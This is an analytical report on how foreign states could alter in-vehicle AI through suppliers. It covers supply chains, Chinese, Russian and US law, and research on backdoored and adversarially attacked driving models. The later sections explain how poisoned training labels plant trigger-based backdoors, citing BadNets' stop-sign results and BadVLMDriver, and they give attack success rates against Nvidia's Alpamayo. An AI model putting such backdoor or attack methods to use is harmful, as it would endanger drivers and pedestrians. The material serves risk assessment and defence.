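# Foreign state influence on in-vehicle AI through suppliers: mechanisms, evidence and risk assessment

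## In-vehicle AI, its suppliers, and the points where a state could intervene

In-vehicle AI is the learned software in a car, van, truck or bus that perceives the road, plans or controls the driving, monitors the driver or answers spoken requests. Engineers train this software on examples instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule, and what it does depends on millions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary program code. Some of it belongs to driver assistance (ADAS), which helps a driver who stays responsible for the car, and some to automated driving (ADS), which does the driving itself. The industry classifies these systems by level. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road constantly, at Level 3 the system drives under set conditions and calls the driver back when necessary, and at Level 4 it needs no driver within its permitted area.

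Hardly any carmaker produces all of its in-vehicle AI alone. Chips, sensors, models and cloud servers come from firms in several countries, and some of these firms are subject to governments that are rivals of the country where the car is driven. A third country, meaning a state outside the jurisdiction where the vehicle is used, might coerce a carmaker or supplier into changing how the vehicle behaves. Coercion here means using law, ownership, threats or control of supplies to make a firm do what it would not otherwise do.

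The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by the EU member states, the European Commission and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, found no recorded attack directly on a vehicle's onboard AI. It also warned that such an attack would be difficult to prove or attribute because the systems are so complex. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore less reassuring than it would be for attacks that leave clear traces.

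### What the system consists of

A driving system works in stages. Perception software turns camera images, radar echoes and the returns from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as pedestrians, lorries, stop signs and lane edges. Sensor fusion combines data from the different sensors, since cameras are good for identifying objects and radar for measuring how fast they are approaching. Localisation places the vehicle on a map, ideally accurately enough to tell which lane it is in. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts them into steering, braking and acceleration. In some newer designs, a single network does most of this, from image to path, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect.

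Driver monitoring systems use a camera in the cabin to track the driver's face and eyes, and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive enough to take over. At Level 2 and Level 3 this is a safety function in its own right, because the driver is the fallback.

Voice assistants recognise speech and, increasingly, pass it to a large language model that sets a destination or changes the cabin temperature. They have less to do with steering and brakes than other in-vehicle AI, but the model often runs on a server, where the provider can replace it without sending anything to the car.

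### Who supplies what

The industry sorts suppliers into tiers by their distance from the carmaker. A Tier 1 supplier usually sells finished units, such as radars or driving computers, directly to the carmaker. A Tier 2 supplier sells to the Tier 1 firm, and a Tier 3 supplier is further up the supply chain.

A car connects to the mobile network through a telematics control unit, which carmakers buy from international suppliers such as LG, Marelli and Continental. The unit contains a communications module, and Rhodium Group's *Car Trouble* names the Chinese-owned firm Quectel as a major supplier of these modules to Tier 1 companies. The report analysed the US connected vehicle rule, which bars certain vehicle software and hardware linked to China or Russia, when it was still a proposal. Microcontrollers, circuit boards and Wi-Fi modules come from further up the supply chain, and many of their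 supply chains probably have some link to China too. A carmaker that has never signed a contract with a Chinese electronics firm may therefore still have Chinese modules in its cars.

The chips that run the models on board come from Nvidia in the United States, Mobileye in Israel, Huawei and Horizon Robotics in China, and a few carmakers that design their own. Carmakers usually buy cameras, radars and lidars from Tier 1 firms. They develop the models themselves or get them from a specialist such as Mobileye or the Chinese company Momenta.

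Training data has the most varied origins. Test cars and customers' cars record it, contractors label it, and simulators produce a growing part of it. Nvidia also supplies software for this part of the chain. *Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026), an article by the Chinese automotive news service Gasgoo, describes how carmakers train and check driving models using real road scenes rebuilt with Nvidia's Omniverse software and complex scenes generated with its Cosmos software.

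The back end consists of cloud servers that collect data from the vehicles, send over-the-air updates (new software or settings delivered wirelessly after sale) and pass on remote commands such as lock, unlock, start and stop.

### One perception model, from first recording to update

Suppose a carmaker wants a model that finds pedestrians and traffic signs in camera images. For scale, the driver assistance system that Mercedes-Benz will offer in Germany in 2027 feeds raw data from ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors into one computer, according to Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany*.

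Developing in-vehicle AI begins with recording street scenes from cars. A labelling contractor's staff then mark every pedestrian and note the type of every sign. The operator of the cars can change the model by choosing which streets and weather it will learn from, and the contractor can change it through the labels. A seller of ready-made or simulated scenes can do both for the data it supplies. With millions of images, the buyer will normally check only samples.

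Training then sets the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its output. The procedure looks for values that keep the average penalty for wrong answers as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_{\theta}(x_i)$ the model's output and $\ell$ the penalty. Data suppliers control $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the training team controls $\ell$ and the code that does the search. Teams often start from a model trained by another party, who does not appear in the formula, and part of what that model learned can survive in the new one.

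The formula also shows why a model can have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If some of the examples pair the trigger with a wrong label, the model with the lowest penalty is one that gives the wrong label when the trigger is present and answers correctly otherwise. Ordinary accuracy tests will not detect this because they do not contain the trigger.

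Next, engineers compress the model and translate it for the chip in the car, mostly with tools from the chip's maker. The Tier 1 firm or the carmaker then installs it and connects it to the planning software. This step has its own settings, such as how certain a detection must be before the car brakes. An engineer who raises that threshold changes the car's behaviour without altering the model's parameters.

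How much a carmaker can change its in-vehicle AI depends on what it bought. 思为 and 毓肥 (2026), in *中国电车，告别英伟达时代* ("Chinese electric cars say goodbye to the Nvidia era"), describe two arrangements. Mobileye sold Chinese carmakers its chip and perception software as a closed package. They could not access the underlying data or modify the system, and they had to wait for the development team in Israel before updating it. Nvidia sold them a powerful chip with programming tools, and they wrote their own code. The article is trade commentary by two bloggers, so the details deserve some caution, but the difference matters here because only the supplier can alter the model in a closed package, and the carmaker can look for alterations only by testing how the system behaves.

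In type approval, an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle model meets the rules, relying largely on prototypes and documents from the manufacturer. The authority can reject a vehicle, but it does not edit the AI model inside it.

The model keeps changing after the car is sold. Cars send back new recordings, the training team produces a new version, the carmaker signs it, and the back end distributes it. The cryptographic signature lets the car verify who issued the file and that nobody tampered with it on the way, but not what the file does. The manufacturer itself has to check the content, as experts pointed out to the NIS Cooperation Group, so a manufacturer acting under a state's orders would be checking its own work.

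### Five routes of influence

A state could enter this chain in five ways, which differ mainly in how many people have to cooperate and how early.

| Route | What the state needs | Who has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a model in training | Access to data, labels, training code or the starting model | A few people at the firm that does that piece of work |
| Altering a component | Control over a part's design, built-in software or production | Staff at the part's maker |
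| Sending a malicious update | Someone who can write the update, and a valid signature | The author; the signer only if the signer is also under pressure |
| Using an existing remote command | An order to whoever operates the command servers | The operator |
| Withholding parts or updates | Power to forbid or block a delivery | The supplier, and soon the customer |

Interference in training requires the most patience, because the state has to act months or years before it wants the effect, and each retraining may weaken or erase what it planted. But the change is hard to spot among the model's millions of parameters. The carmaker may never know about it, and if the state pressures a labelling contractor, the company that trains the model may not know either. One of the EU's official scenarios involves a model altered in this way, which misreads the road only in specific situations abroad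 or after a command.

An altered component can affect what a perception model receives without changing the model itself. A camera, for example, contains its own image-processing software, and a change to that software alters the picture before it reaches any perception model. Someone who examined only the model would find nothing wrong. However, a Tier 2 or Tier 3 firm may not know which vehicles its part will go into or what software will process its output, so it has less control over the result than the firm that writes the driving software. The maker of a part with its own network connection could have more control, since it may still be able to reach the part after sale.

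Updates let a state wait for a crisis, rather than plan ahead, and then have new software sent to cars that passed every earlier test. The direct way is to pressure the carmaker, which signs the updates. Pressuring a Tier 1 firm can also work if the carmaker accepts the firm's file and signs it in good faith. Updates reach many cars, and ordinary commercial practice is increasing that number. dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz will deliver the German system, which it developed with Nvidia, over the air to cars that customers already own.

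Remote commands need no new software. Many manufacturers can immobilise a vehicle remotely, usually as part of an anti-theft service, and the NIS Cooperation Group calls the possibility of remote manipulation a common feature of modern vehicles. A state would need only an order and someone at the back end to carry it out. But a command can do only what it was designed to do, so it may keep a fleet from starting but cannot make a perception model overlook a pedestrian. This route bypasses the AI, but it belongs here because the same firms control it.

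Supply leverage is the power that comes from being able to withhold parts, materials, software or updates that a buyer cannot quickly replace. The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026) puts withholding in the same category as sabotage, because it defines a supply chain incident as one in which something arrives that should not, such as malware in an update, or something that should arrive does not. Withholding is the easiest route for a state because it can be done openly through export licensing, without a firm willing to deceive its customers. For example, US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 forbid data centres outside the United States from providing significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Those rules are aimed at AI companies in general and are not specific to cars.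 A car that stops receiving updates can still be driven, but its security flaws remain unpatched and its driving software becomes outdated.

The routes can also be combined. An update can switch on a dormant function in a component, and neither the update nor the component need look suspicious by itself.

### Coercion is not hacking

A state can also hack a supplier. The effect on the vehicle might be the same as if the state had coerced the firm, but a hacked firm does not know at first what has happened, and once it finds out it has every reason to investigate, revoke the compromised keys and warn its customers. In a coerced firm, at least some staff know, and the firm may be under orders to keep quiet. It also has legitimate access to the code and signing keys, so defences against outsiders do not stop it.

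A firm's willingness to cooperate affects the chance of discovery more than it affects the vehicle. Reluctant managers can delay, do the job badly or let the story get out, so a state that expects this may prefer to recruit one engineer without their knowledge. This case falls between coercion and intrusion because the firm is unaware of the operation but the engineer has authorised access.

In its toolbox, the NIS Cooperation Group lists state-linked hacking groups, insiders and high-risk suppliers separately. It defines a high-risk supplier as one that is likely to be subject to interference from a third country or that otherwise raises the likelihood or impact of a compromise. Jurisdiction, ownership, poor security and refusal to cooperate with audits all count towards that judgement. The label is a working concept without legal force and does not imply that the supplier has done anything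 wrong.

The concern here is altered vehicle behaviour, which is a separate problem from data collection. Vehicles record locations, streets and faces, and a government that obtains those records gains intelligence without changing how the car drives. The two problems overlap because the same modem and servers carry data from the car and updates to it.

### Driving AI that already crosses rival jurisdictions

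Momenta is the clearest example of Chinese driving software in foreign brands. TechNode's *BMW, Mercedes and Audi have all picked Momenta to supply assisted driving* (2025) reported that by July 2025 all three brands had chosen it for models on the Chinese market. The problem of a third country arises only with exports, since in China the software is domestic and under domestic jurisdiction. KrASIA's *From China to Europe, Momenta pairs new chip* reported in 2025 that the Chinese carmaker SAIC, a major shareholder in Momenta, would launch two models of its IM brand in Europe with Momenta's driving technology. In September 2026 Momenta agreed with a Stellantis joint venture to develop driver assistance for new Peugeot and Jeep models, for sale in China, Europe and other markets. Its software has been on the road in more than 1.2 million vehicles, according to Reuters' *Stellantis turns to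 Chinese firm Momenta for autonomous driving* (2026). This is a change from the market Rhodium Group described before the US rule was final, when Chinese driving software went mainly to Chinese carmakers and international brands tended to rely on Bosch, Continental or Aptiv.

In the other direction, Nvidia led the Chinese market for driving-computer chips from January to September 2026, with 2.31 million units and a 45% share, according to Gasgoo. 思为 and 毓肥 use data from the same research institute but include chips that run both the cockpit and the driving. They put Nvidia's share at 37.4% for the same months and 53.8% for 2025. TechInsights' *2026 Beijing Auto Show* (2026) noted that the robotaxi companies Pony.ai and WeRide presented new Level 4 computers with Nvidia chips in Beijing in 2026, despite pressure to buy Chinese. BYD, Nio and Xpeng make their own driving chips, and The Next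 Web's *China’s biggest carmakers are designing their own driving chips* gives US export controls as one reason. Xpeng has also sold its chip to Volkswagen.

These dependencies give the two governments different openings. Momenta supplies the driving software, so a state with power over Momenta could try to intervene through training and updates. Chinese carmakers that write their own models for Nvidia's chips control that layer themselves. The US government could in principle act through the chips or their software tools, but the leverage it visibly uses is over supply. This leverage extends to carmakers that have replaced Nvidia's chips in their cars, because they still want Nvidia chips for training. 思为 and 毓肥 cite a list of US export licences on which Li Auto had approval for 8,260 advanced data-centre chips, Great Wall for 4,800 and BYD for 4,000. None of these had shipped when Nvidia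 announced, in the week the new US computing rules took effect, that it would stop supplying its H200 training chip to China.

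## What laws and ownership show about a state's power over suppliers

A government that wants a supplier to alter a driving model needs some power over that supplier. The easiest evidence of that power to obtain is in statutes, share registers and party rules, because most of them are public. Debate about them has mostly concerned China, and has mostly focused on data rather than on how a product behaves.

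### The National Intelligence Law

Most of the dispute concerns two articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies "require relevant organs, organizations and citizens to provide necessary support, assistance and cooperation". These agencies are the state security organs, military intelligence and the intelligence arms of the police. The legislature amended the law in 2018, and a summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site, lists the same Article 14 power.

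The law offers those who help with intelligence work protection, rewards and compensation for property losses. Its written penalties are light. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs intelligence work risks dismissal, a warning or up to 15 days in detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law sets no separate penalty for declining to help. Article 27 gives anyone the right to report agents who exceed their powers.

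The scope of the duty depends on the meaning of "intelligence work", which the law does not define. Article 2 ties it to informing major decisions and preventing risks to listed national interests, from sovereignty to sustainable economic development. Article 11 is narrower and concerns information about acts against China's security that foreigners commit, direct or pay for. Article 10 lets the intelligence agencies use whatever methods and channels they need, at home and abroad.

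### How scholars read the duty

In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) set out the broad reading of the law a few weeks after it passed. He argued that it shifted citizens' obligations from defence, such as not harming national security, to offence, or actively helping to gather intelligence. He found no provision allowing a person to refuse, no procedure for suspending an improper demand, and no distinction between obstructing an agent and failing to assist. A draft from May 2017 had named enterprises among those who must help. Legislators removed the word, but Tanner pointed out that officials could still approach a company's staff as citizens.

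*Arbitrage of the TikTok ban* (Bu, 2026) also takes the broad view that Chinese law requires all companies to assist with intelligence activities. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), goes furthest and claims that Article 7 compels citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. That overstates the text, which contains a duty to help but no instruction to steal.

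The Beijing law professor Gu Bin, by contrast, argued that intelligence work under the law must be defensive and that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying. The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu had thereby conceded the obligation and was disputing only when the spying may begin. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that the drafters of Article 7 meant it to require active participation in gathering information. He noted that the penalties apply only to obstruction, that the phrase "in accordance with law" may bring in other statutes, such as the one protecting personal data, and that Article 11 is probably the best guide to what the agencies are supposed to collect. But he also thought that a direct request from security officials would be hard to resist meaningfully.

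Lawyers also disagree about whether the law applies outside China. Huawei, which makes driving chips as well as telecoms equipment, commissioned a legal opinion from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US telecoms regulator in 2018. Zhong Lun argued that the law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The American law professor Donald Clarke rejected the opinion, but his colleague Jacques deLisle filed a statement that largely supported Huawei, as Clarke acknowledged in a note reposted in *Huawei* (2019). Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the independence of Zhong Lun, whose managing partner was also a deputy party secretary. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could cover foreign subsidiaries, although it worked from an English translation and did not claim to interpret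 the law as a Chinese court would.

Whether Chinese law applies outside China matters less for vehicles than for data stored abroad, because engineers who train a model or sign an update in Shanghai are within Chinese jurisdiction wherever the car drives. It becomes important only if a carmaker moves that work, or the signing keys, to a subsidiary in Europe. Beijing's assurance also concerns conduct abroad. The Financial Times quoted Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, who accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to obey local law when they operate in other countries.

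Some analysts think the law's wording hardly matters. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, describes the law as codifying existing practice. In 2012, five years before the law, US congressional investigators had already concluded that Huawei and ZTE would have to cooperate if the Chinese state wanted to use their systems for malicious purposes. They did not conclude that this had ever happened. A post on The Strategist, an Australian defence think tank's blog, raises the question of whether any Chinese company is free to act independently on sensitive matters, since without real rule of law it has few means of resisting.

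The view that the Chinese state influences firms mainly through informal power has the best support, because Tanner and Daum read the text very differently but both think that a firm facing security officials has little to protect it. If this view is right, Article 7 should not be treated as the main evidence, since it adds little to what was already known about China, and the lack of a similar law in another country is not very reassuring.

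### From intelligence to sabotage

On the text alone, the duty to support intelligence work does not obviously extend to sabotaging a product sold abroad. Altering a model so that it misreads the road is hard to fit into Article 11 because the alteration collects no information, and even broad readings of the law are mainly about gathering and handing over information.

It could still cover the preparation. Hidden access to a fleet of cars is a normal intelligence tool, since it would let an agency follow a particular vehicle or listen to its passengers, and "support" could plausibly include building that access in. The agency could later use it to send a command that stops the cars. The supplier would then have done only what the broad reading requires, and the state would carry out the harmful step itself. Article 17 comes closest to covering tampering with equipment. It allows agents to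 requisition communications equipment and premises and to install devices there, but they must restore everything afterwards, so it fits a listening post much better than a modified production line.

Other Chinese laws reach beyond intelligence. The National People's Congress' *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) obliges citizens and organisations to give the police, the state security organs and the military the support they need. The National Defence Mobilisation Law lets the legislature's standing committee put the economy, including foreign assets in China, on a war footing if sovereignty, unification or territorial integrity is under threat. An amended version came into force on 1 October 2026. In a war over Taiwan, officials could use these laws without having to argue that a demand counted as "intelligence work". However, general duties of support and mobilisation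 fall well short of an explicit power to order a defect in exported goods.

The US government included sabotage among its concerns when it wrote its connected vehicle rule. *Connected Vehicle Cybersecurity*, a memo for the German Council on Foreign Relations (Weber and Pericàs Riera, 2025), quotes its concern about "undue risk of sabotage to or subversion of" the design, production and operation of digital technology. Weber and Pericàs Riera trace this concern to the long-term behaviour of the Chinese and Russian governments, and one of the two researchers has warned that suppliers give these states "privileged access" to vehicles. These are judgements about intentions and opportunity, and they do not depend on any particular article of Chinese law.

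A gap in its own laws would hardly stop a government prepared to cause crashes abroad, but it may matter more to the people who receive the order. A manager who does not want to comply has a better legal argument against sabotage than against handing over data. Under Article 7, however, the manager may be able to discuss the order safely only with the officials who gave it.

### Software flaws reported to the state

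Since 1 September 2021, China has also required makers of network products to report newly discovered vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry's platform forwards each report to a centre under the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. Nobody may share information about an undisclosed vulnerability with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker.

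The rules require a company to repair a flaw, not to create one or leave one open. But the state gains time to exploit the flaw, because the police's intelligence arm, one of the agencies the intelligence law empowers, could learn of a weakness in a telematics unit before cars abroad receive the repair. An attack during that interval would be hacking rather than coercion. The interval can be long, since the carmaker has to test a supplier's fix before distributing it.

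This mechanism is probably more useful against modems and servers than against driving models. A vulnerability in ordinary software is a specific error that someone can describe and fix, but a perception model that tends to misread a certain kind of sign has no faulty line of code to report. It is unclear whether the makers of such models would consider that tendency reportable.

### Shares and party branches

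The city government of Shanghai owns SAIC, a major shareholder in Momenta, so a Chinese public authority indirectly owns part of a company that supplies in-vehicle AI for foreign cars. It is less clear how much power this gives the city. Shareholders appoint directors and approve budgets, but they do not vote on training data or detection thresholds. A state owner that wanted to change a model would still need someone inside the company to do it, although its influence over appointments would help.

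The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In state-owned firms, the party committee discusses major decisions before management takes them. In private firms, the party organisation has a weaker formal role, mainly guiding the company, overseeing its compliance with the law and leading the trade union. A party branch gives the state a contact who knows which engineers work on what, but its existence is not evidence that it directs product development. Practically every large Chinese company has a branch, so having one does not help a buyer tell one Chinese supplier from another.

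Huawei's shareholders are known, but who controls the company is disputed. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1% of the holding company, and a trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees. In 2019 Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke suggested that this might make Huawei state-owned in effect, because Chinese unions belong to a federation under party leadership. Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?* responded to them on whether the shares belong to the employees or count as union assets, and on how much say the employees' "virtual" shares give them. The answer may not matter much for coercion, because Articles 7 and 14 apply to private and state-owned firms alike. Ownership has more bearing on how willingly a firm would cooperate than on whether the state could approach it.

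Foreign companies in China are exposed too, including Western carmakers with development centres there. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work locally for US firms to assist intelligence efforts (NCSC, 2023). In testimony to a US Senate committee, Doshi (2024) described market access as another lever. A company that earns much of its money in China can be pressured by the threat of losing that income, even if no statute applies to it.

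Finding out who controls a supplier can be risky. Rules that China issued in 2026 prohibit unlawful investigations of supply chains but do not define what makes an investigation unlawful. According to Lawfare, regulators could treat ordinary checks, such as mapping a supplier's owners, auditing its subcontractors or inspecting a factory, as unauthorised intelligence gathering. Chinese secrecy law also has a new category of "work secrets", which covers information below the level of a state secret whose release might have harmful effects (Swedish National China Centre, 2025). A carmaker that asks a Chinese Tier 2 supplier about its ties to the state may get no answer simply because the supplier's staff are unsure what they may say.

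### Connected cars on China's own roads

Chinese authorities worry about foreign cars much as Western governments worry about Chinese ones. *Smartphones on wheels*, a study of Chinese regulations and standards by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, quotes a Shenzhen city bureau that lists remote attacks and the takeover of connected vehicles among the growing dangers. China's standards authority has written that foreign manufacturers' vehicles pose "potential and incalculable security risks" to national security and the country's geographic data.

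Airports, government offices and other sites in China kept Tesla's cars out, although the company has built cars in Shanghai since 2019 and opened a data centre there in 2021. At the airport in Yueyang, a notice in the car park declared the area confidential and barred Teslas, and staff explained that the cars can record their surroundings after the owner has left. These restrictions were informal. In April 2024 the Model 3 and Model Y passed an officially voluntary data security test run by the Chinese carmakers' association and CNCERT/CC. Tesla said it had sought the certificate to get its cars into more of these places.

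OSW describes five requirements in the current version of the test. For example, a car must detect and anonymise at least 90% of the faces and licence plates it films, and it may not collect data from the cabin unless the driver switches this on. All five concern data, so a car could pass all of them and still have a backdoor in its perception model. The Tesla case is good evidence that Beijing can make a foreign manufacturer change its practices without a formal order, by inconveniencing its customers, but it is no evidence that Beijing has ever interfered with how a Tesla drives.

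China controls driving functions through its approval of updates. Since 2021 the industry ministry has forbidden carmakers to add or change automated driving functions over the air without its approval, and it requires them to register other software updates. The ministry therefore learns what each carmaker intends to change and can hold an update back. It does not write the updates, but the procedure brings it into regular contact with the people who build and release driving software, so the state would know whom to approach if it wanted their help.

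*China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that a national standard published on 2 July 2026 will also require vehicles with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. The standard applies to newly approved models from January 2027. Its stated purpose is safety, and there is a reasonable case for it, since a manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in a driving function should be able to act quickly across a whole fleet.

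Neither the update rules nor the standard governs cars on foreign roads, but carmakers like to use one electronic platform for several markets, so functions required in China will probably appear in exported cars too. By OSW's count, Chinese brands sold about 810,000 vehicles in Europe in 2025. Remote control is already common, though, so the standard gives Chinese manufacturers little they could not have had anyway. The larger change is that they will have to maintain remote control and demonstrate it to the state.

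China's cybersecurity rules for vehicles also show which attacks its regulators consider possible. They require manufacturers to verify remote commands and updates, and to protect settings such as brake configuration and airbag thresholds from unauthorised changes. These requirements guard against intruders. Beijing has relied on data rules, certification and restricted access to address risks from foreign manufacturers themselves. OSW calls China's approach defensive so far and concludes that offensive use "cannot be ruled out", especially in a war. This modest claim could be made about any state with a large car industry and capable intelligence services.

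### The same questions for Russia and the United States

Russian law is more explicit than Chinese law about altering equipment. Article 15 of the 1995 law on the Federal Security Service (FSB) requires companies that provide communications services in Russia to add hardware and software to their systems when the FSB demands it, and to create the other conditions it needs for its operations. The requirement is meant for surveillance, and a maker of driving software would be covered only if it also provided communications services in Russia. These legal powers are strong, but they affect few cars abroad because Russia exports far less in-vehicle AI than China or the United States does.

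American surveillance law also imposes a broad duty to assist. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can direct communications providers to help it collect foreigners' communications, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that US providers store abroad. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes how governments have responded to foreign surveillance by requiring local companies to store data locally and by demanding providers immune from foreign jurisdiction. The American laws differ from China's in their limits. Tanner pointed to the detailed definitions and prohibitions in the executive order on US intelligence activities, and to the many lawsuits in which companies and foundations have challenged information requests and the secrecy clauses attached to them.

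In the best-known attempt to make a company alter its own product, a US federal magistrate ordered Apple in February 2016 to write software that would disable security features on an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple publicly refused and challenged the order in court. The Justice Department withdrew in March after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The case concerned a single phone in a criminal investigation, which is very different from sabotaging cars, but the order did demand a special version of the software that only the manufacturer could sign.

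The United States has also used export controls to restrict a software service abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A car's voice assistant that depends on a foreign supplier's language model could stop working in the same way, though the onboard driving functions would continue to work.

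The US government has similar powers over ownership. Bu describes how the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a takeover even after it has closed, and how in 2019 it ordered the Chinese company Kunlun Tech to sell the dating app Grindr over fears about access to personal data. The president can block a deal on credible evidence that a foreign owner "may take actions that threaten to impair" national security, so the government does not have to show that the owner has already taken such actions. China has introduced countermeasures, and some firms now face contradictory orders. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that a company in China may break Chinese law if it follows US guidance on Huawei's AI chips. In an earlier dispute, a European customer withheld nearly 100 million yuan from a Chinese firm under US sanctions.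 The firm sued in China, and the customer had to get a US licence and pay.

In these American cases, both the orders and the companies' responses are known. Apple resisted and Anthropic complied. There is no similar evidence for Chinese suppliers of in-vehicle AI. No public record shows a Chinese agency ordering a carmaker or supplier to alter a driving model, but the intelligence law imposes secrecy duties, so such a record would not be expected even if an order existed. The laws also give no evidence of how a company would react. Ren Zhengfei has said that Huawei would refuse to spy for the state, but that is easy to say until the state asks. American secrecy orders also keep some demands hidden, but the gap in the evidence is smaller because companies can contest the orders in court and sometimes disclose them later.

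On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a data-centre chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia also sells car chips in China. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who reportedly considered tracking and remote shutdown technically mature. It published no technical proof, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. The regulator's suspicion rested on a proposed US law and on what experts thought feasible, which is much the same kind of evidence that Western governments have about Chinese driving software.

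## What experiments show about hiding and finding altered behaviour in driving models

Even if a state finds someone at a supplier who will alter a driving model, the altered model still has to pass the carmaker's tests, drive normally for months or years, and then misbehave when the state wants it to. Researchers have been studying how feasible this is since 2017, and others have been developing ways to detect it.

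### How one model can have two behaviours

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) pictures a backdoor as two networks that receive the same camera image. One classifies traffic signs, and the other only checks for a trigger, such as a particular sticker. A final stage outputs the first network's answer unless the second detects the trigger, when it outputs the attacker's chosen answer instead. A buyer who had specified the model's structure would notice the extra network, so the attacker trains a single network of the ordinary size to do both jobs. This is possible because such networks usually have more capacity than their task requires.

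The finished model has no separate malicious part that an engineer could find by reading the file. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign model that responded only to the trigger, but they did so by showing the model the trigger, which an outside inspector would not have.

Almost anything the model can perceive could serve as a trigger, but a common object would set off the backdoor during ordinary test drives, and a very unusual one may be hard to put in front of the right car at the right time. Stickers and painted signs also affect only one place at a time. To affect a whole fleet at once, a state would probably need a trigger that reaches every car, such as a value in the data the back end sends out.

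### Fooling a model that nobody has altered

Attackers can also mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. They search for a pattern that the model misreads and put it on a sign or a vehicle, or they send false signals to a sensor. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples, and Gu and colleagues compare them to bugs in a non-malicious model. The pattern's appearance depends on the model's weaknesses, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose an inconspicuous trigger in advance.

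*AdvMTO* (2026) reviews the methods. Some researchers design camouflage that misleads cameras from several angles. Others build objects with shapes that lidar misreads, add false points to the lidar's returns or remove real ones. Some objects mislead cameras and lidar together, and other attacks disturb the timing between sensors.

Current driving models are still vulnerable to attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two versions of Alpamayo, an Nvidia model that reasons about a scene before it chooses a path, in a closed loop, where the model's decisions affected what it encountered next. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases against Alpamayo 1 and 48% against Alpamayo 1.5. Attacks that changed the content of the model's reasoning succeeded in 48% to 62% of cases against Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% against Alpamayo 1.5. However, Alpamayo 1.5 was easier to slow down.

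An attack's success also depends on the traffic situation. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of test scenarios for driving systems, adversarial patches clearly impaired object detection when the car was passing oncoming traffic but had little effect during right turns. Camouflage had the opposite pattern.

None of this requires a supplier's help, so it is weak evidence about the risk from suppliers. But a supplier could make these attacks much easier. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) points out that much of the research on trajectory prediction assumes complete access to the model, while outsiders cannot see inside most automated driving systems. A state could obtain that access by demanding a copy of the model from the firm that trained it. Its specialists could then search the copy for weaknesses without anyone having to change anything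 in the cars.

### Backdoors in driving models

In the early traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues used a US dataset of 8,612 images to train three altered models, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note. They assumed the attacker controlled the whole training process, as a firm hired to train a model would. The models classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unaltered model, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have accepted at least two of them. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. An altered model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

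Later work studied models that do more of the driving. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that by 2024 a project called BadVLMDriver had used physical objects as triggers for vision-language models, which process images and text together.

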